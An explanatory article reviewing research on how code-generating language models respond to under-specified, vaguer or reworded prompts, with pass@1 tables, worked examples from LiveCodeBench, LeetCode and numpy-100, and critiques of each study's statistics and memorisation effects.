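Losing a requirement does less harm if another part of the prompt also implies it. Akli, Cordy and colleagues investigated this in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, published in April 2026. They compared HumanEval's short docstrings with 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems, which have a full description, limits on the inputs, a format for input and output, and worked samples. GPT-5-mini altered the prompts from both benchmarks, and ten models wrote one program for each. The average changes in pass@1, in percentage points, were:

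| Change | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one requirement | −11.8 | −0.9 |
| Use vaguer words and names | −7.1 | −0.2 |
| Add typos and formatting errors | −1.0 | −0.4 |

One LiveCodeBench problem asks for the smallest possible sum of n "distinct positive integers", no two of which add up to k. Without the words "distinct positive", the problem has no answer, because negative numbers could make the sum as low as you like. But the prompt still contains a sample in which n is 5, k is 4 and the answer is 18. The numbers 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 give that sum, so a careful reader can recover the missing words.

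The contrast between the benchmarks has other causes too. The models solved an average of 73% of HumanEval but only 24% of LiveCodeBench, so their LiveCodeBench scores had less room to fall. But even relative to the original scores, removing a requirement caused a 16% drop on HumanEval and only a 4% drop on LiveCodeBench. The requirements removed from LiveCodeBench may also have mattered less. Many were limits on input size, which may not be needed to write a correct program, whereas one HumanEval prompt lost the instruction to insert a number "between every two consecutive elements" of a list.

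GPT-5-mini was an exception to the near-zero effect. After a requirement was removed, it failed 105 LiveCodeBench problems that it had solved before and solved 65 that it had failed. (The paper lists these counts under GPT-4o-mini, but they match GPT-5-mini's scores.) The difference is about three standard errors from zero, so richer descriptions reduced the damage for this model but didn't eliminate it.

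### Can a vaguer prompt work better?

The average score changes are near zero because many gains and losses nearly cancel out. With vaguer wording, the average model solved 41 LiveCodeBench problems it had failed before and failed 43 it had solved before. Akli and colleagues read through improved programs and concluded that some of the original prompts had contained misleading cues.

In one problem, a traveller has to visit every city in a road network by the shortest route. The right answer is twice the total length of the roads minus the longest path through the network. A model subtracted the longest single road and got 14 instead of 11. It used the correct method when the prompt omitted a line limiting each road's length to a billion. Akli and colleagues suggest that this limit, together with a warning about overflow, had led the model to the wrong formula. In another problem, replacing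 "currency" with "resource" changed the order in which a model worked through a chain of exchanges, and its program then passed.

Some of the misleading cues concerned the input format. When the prompt was missing a requirement, Claude Sonnet 4 failed 69 problems it had solved with the original prompt, but solved 54 it had originally failed. According to Akli and colleagues, the original program for 21 of those 54 used the right algorithm but read its input in the wrong format. Those 21 failures were real, but they don't show that the model couldn't solve the problems.

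These explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them yet. Each model wrote only one program per prompt, so an improvement could be luck. Akli and colleagues point to 69 problems that at least two models newly solved when the wording was vaguer, and 27 when a requirement was missing. But if each of the ten models' improvements fell on random problems, about 60 and 30 problems would meet the same condition by chance.

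They describe their work as exploratory and call for controlled experiments. One such experiment would restore only the suspected cue, such as the limit on road length, and run the prompt many times with and without it. If the cue misleads the model, the success rate should be lower when the cue is present.

### Changes that a model should notice

A stable score isn't always a good sign, because a model that ignored the description would look perfectly robust. If a new wording asks for a different program, the model's program should change too.

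Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, tested this with 50 problems from LeetCode. They removed the worked examples and input limits, then made up to ten successive edits of one kind to each description. Some edits deleted words, some reversed an important word such as "max", and some replaced a common word with obscure jargon. Six models wrote 11,853 programs in total, and the original tests judged them all. The figures below are the percentages that still passed, with the function's own name and with the neutral name `solved`:

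| Edit | Own name | Neutral name |
|---|---|---|
| Delete words | 85 | 65 |
| Replace a word with jargon | 56 | 46 |
| Reverse an important word | 46 | 34 |

After a reversal, passing the old tests usually means that the model solved the old problem instead of the new one. Nearly half of the programs passed when the function kept its name, although the edit may have left the right answer unchanged in some cases. The rest failed, but there were no new tests to show whether they solved the new problem.

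The jargon results are harder to interpret. One problem asks for the number of segments in a text, where a segment is an unbroken run of "non-space characters". The edits changed "characters" to "glyphs", "phonemes" and other terms, and every model still split the text at spaces. Ismailov and Asanova count this as a failure to adapt. But a text has no phonemes in the ordinary sense, and a person given this request would probably also assume the writer meant characters.

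The high score after deletions suggests that the models recognised the problems from the remaining words. Ismailov and Asanova say the shortest prompts had lost 90% of their words, but also that each step deleted 10% of the remaining words. Ten such steps would leave about 35% of the words rather than 10%, which would make the high score less surprising.

Function names helped in every case. The models may have been remembering solutions, but a name such as `count_above` also briefly describes the task. Akli and colleagues found something similar on HumanEval, where vaguer descriptions lowered scores by an average of 3.9 points and vaguer function names by a further 3.2. A test on newly written problems could separate the two explanations, since the models would have no solutions to remember and a name could help only through its meaning.

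### Remembered solutions

Lai and colleagues used rewording to detect and defend against memorisation. They took 20 exercises from numpy-100, a collection for the Python library NumPy whose solutions people had copied several thousand times on GitHub, and changed them in two ways. Surface changes kept the same solution, for example turning "Create a 5x5 matrix" into "I need a matrix sized 5x5". Semantic changes required a different but equally difficult solution, such as finding a minimum instead of a maximum.

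Codex solved 72.5% of the original exercises, 50.8% after surface changes and 23.6% after semantic ones. The drop after surface changes could reflect either memorization or ordinary sensitivity to wording. The semantic changes give clearer evidence of memorization, because the model still produced the answer to the original exercise in 36% of those cases. A model that worked from the changed instructions would be unlikely to do that so often, although the exact percentages are uncertain with only 20 exercises.

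Because of this result, Lai and colleagues altered more than half of the problems in their own benchmark, which they had adapted from Stack Overflow questions. Wherever the meaning changed, they also rewrote the reference solutions and tests, a step missing from *Small Edits, Big Consequences*. This takes a lot of work, since even changing a minimum to a maximum meant finding every related word in the description and updating the surrounding code.

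On these problems, surface changes lowered Codex's score by only 3.4 points and semantic changes by 9.0. Lai and colleagues suggest that the model had memorised fewer of the solutions, since they appear online less often than those in numpy-100. Memorisation could also help explain the drops on damaged HumanEval prompts. Larbi and colleagues acknowledge that part of their result may arise because the damaged prompts no longer match text the models had seen in training.

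A benchmark can have careful tests and still describe its problems unclearly. *DSCodeBench* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark, criticises DS-1000 for vague aims, unclear constraints and irrelevant conversation left over from the original forum posts. If a description can be read in two ways, the tests may reject a program that correctly follows one reading, and a rewording that happens to favour the reading the tests accept will raise the score.
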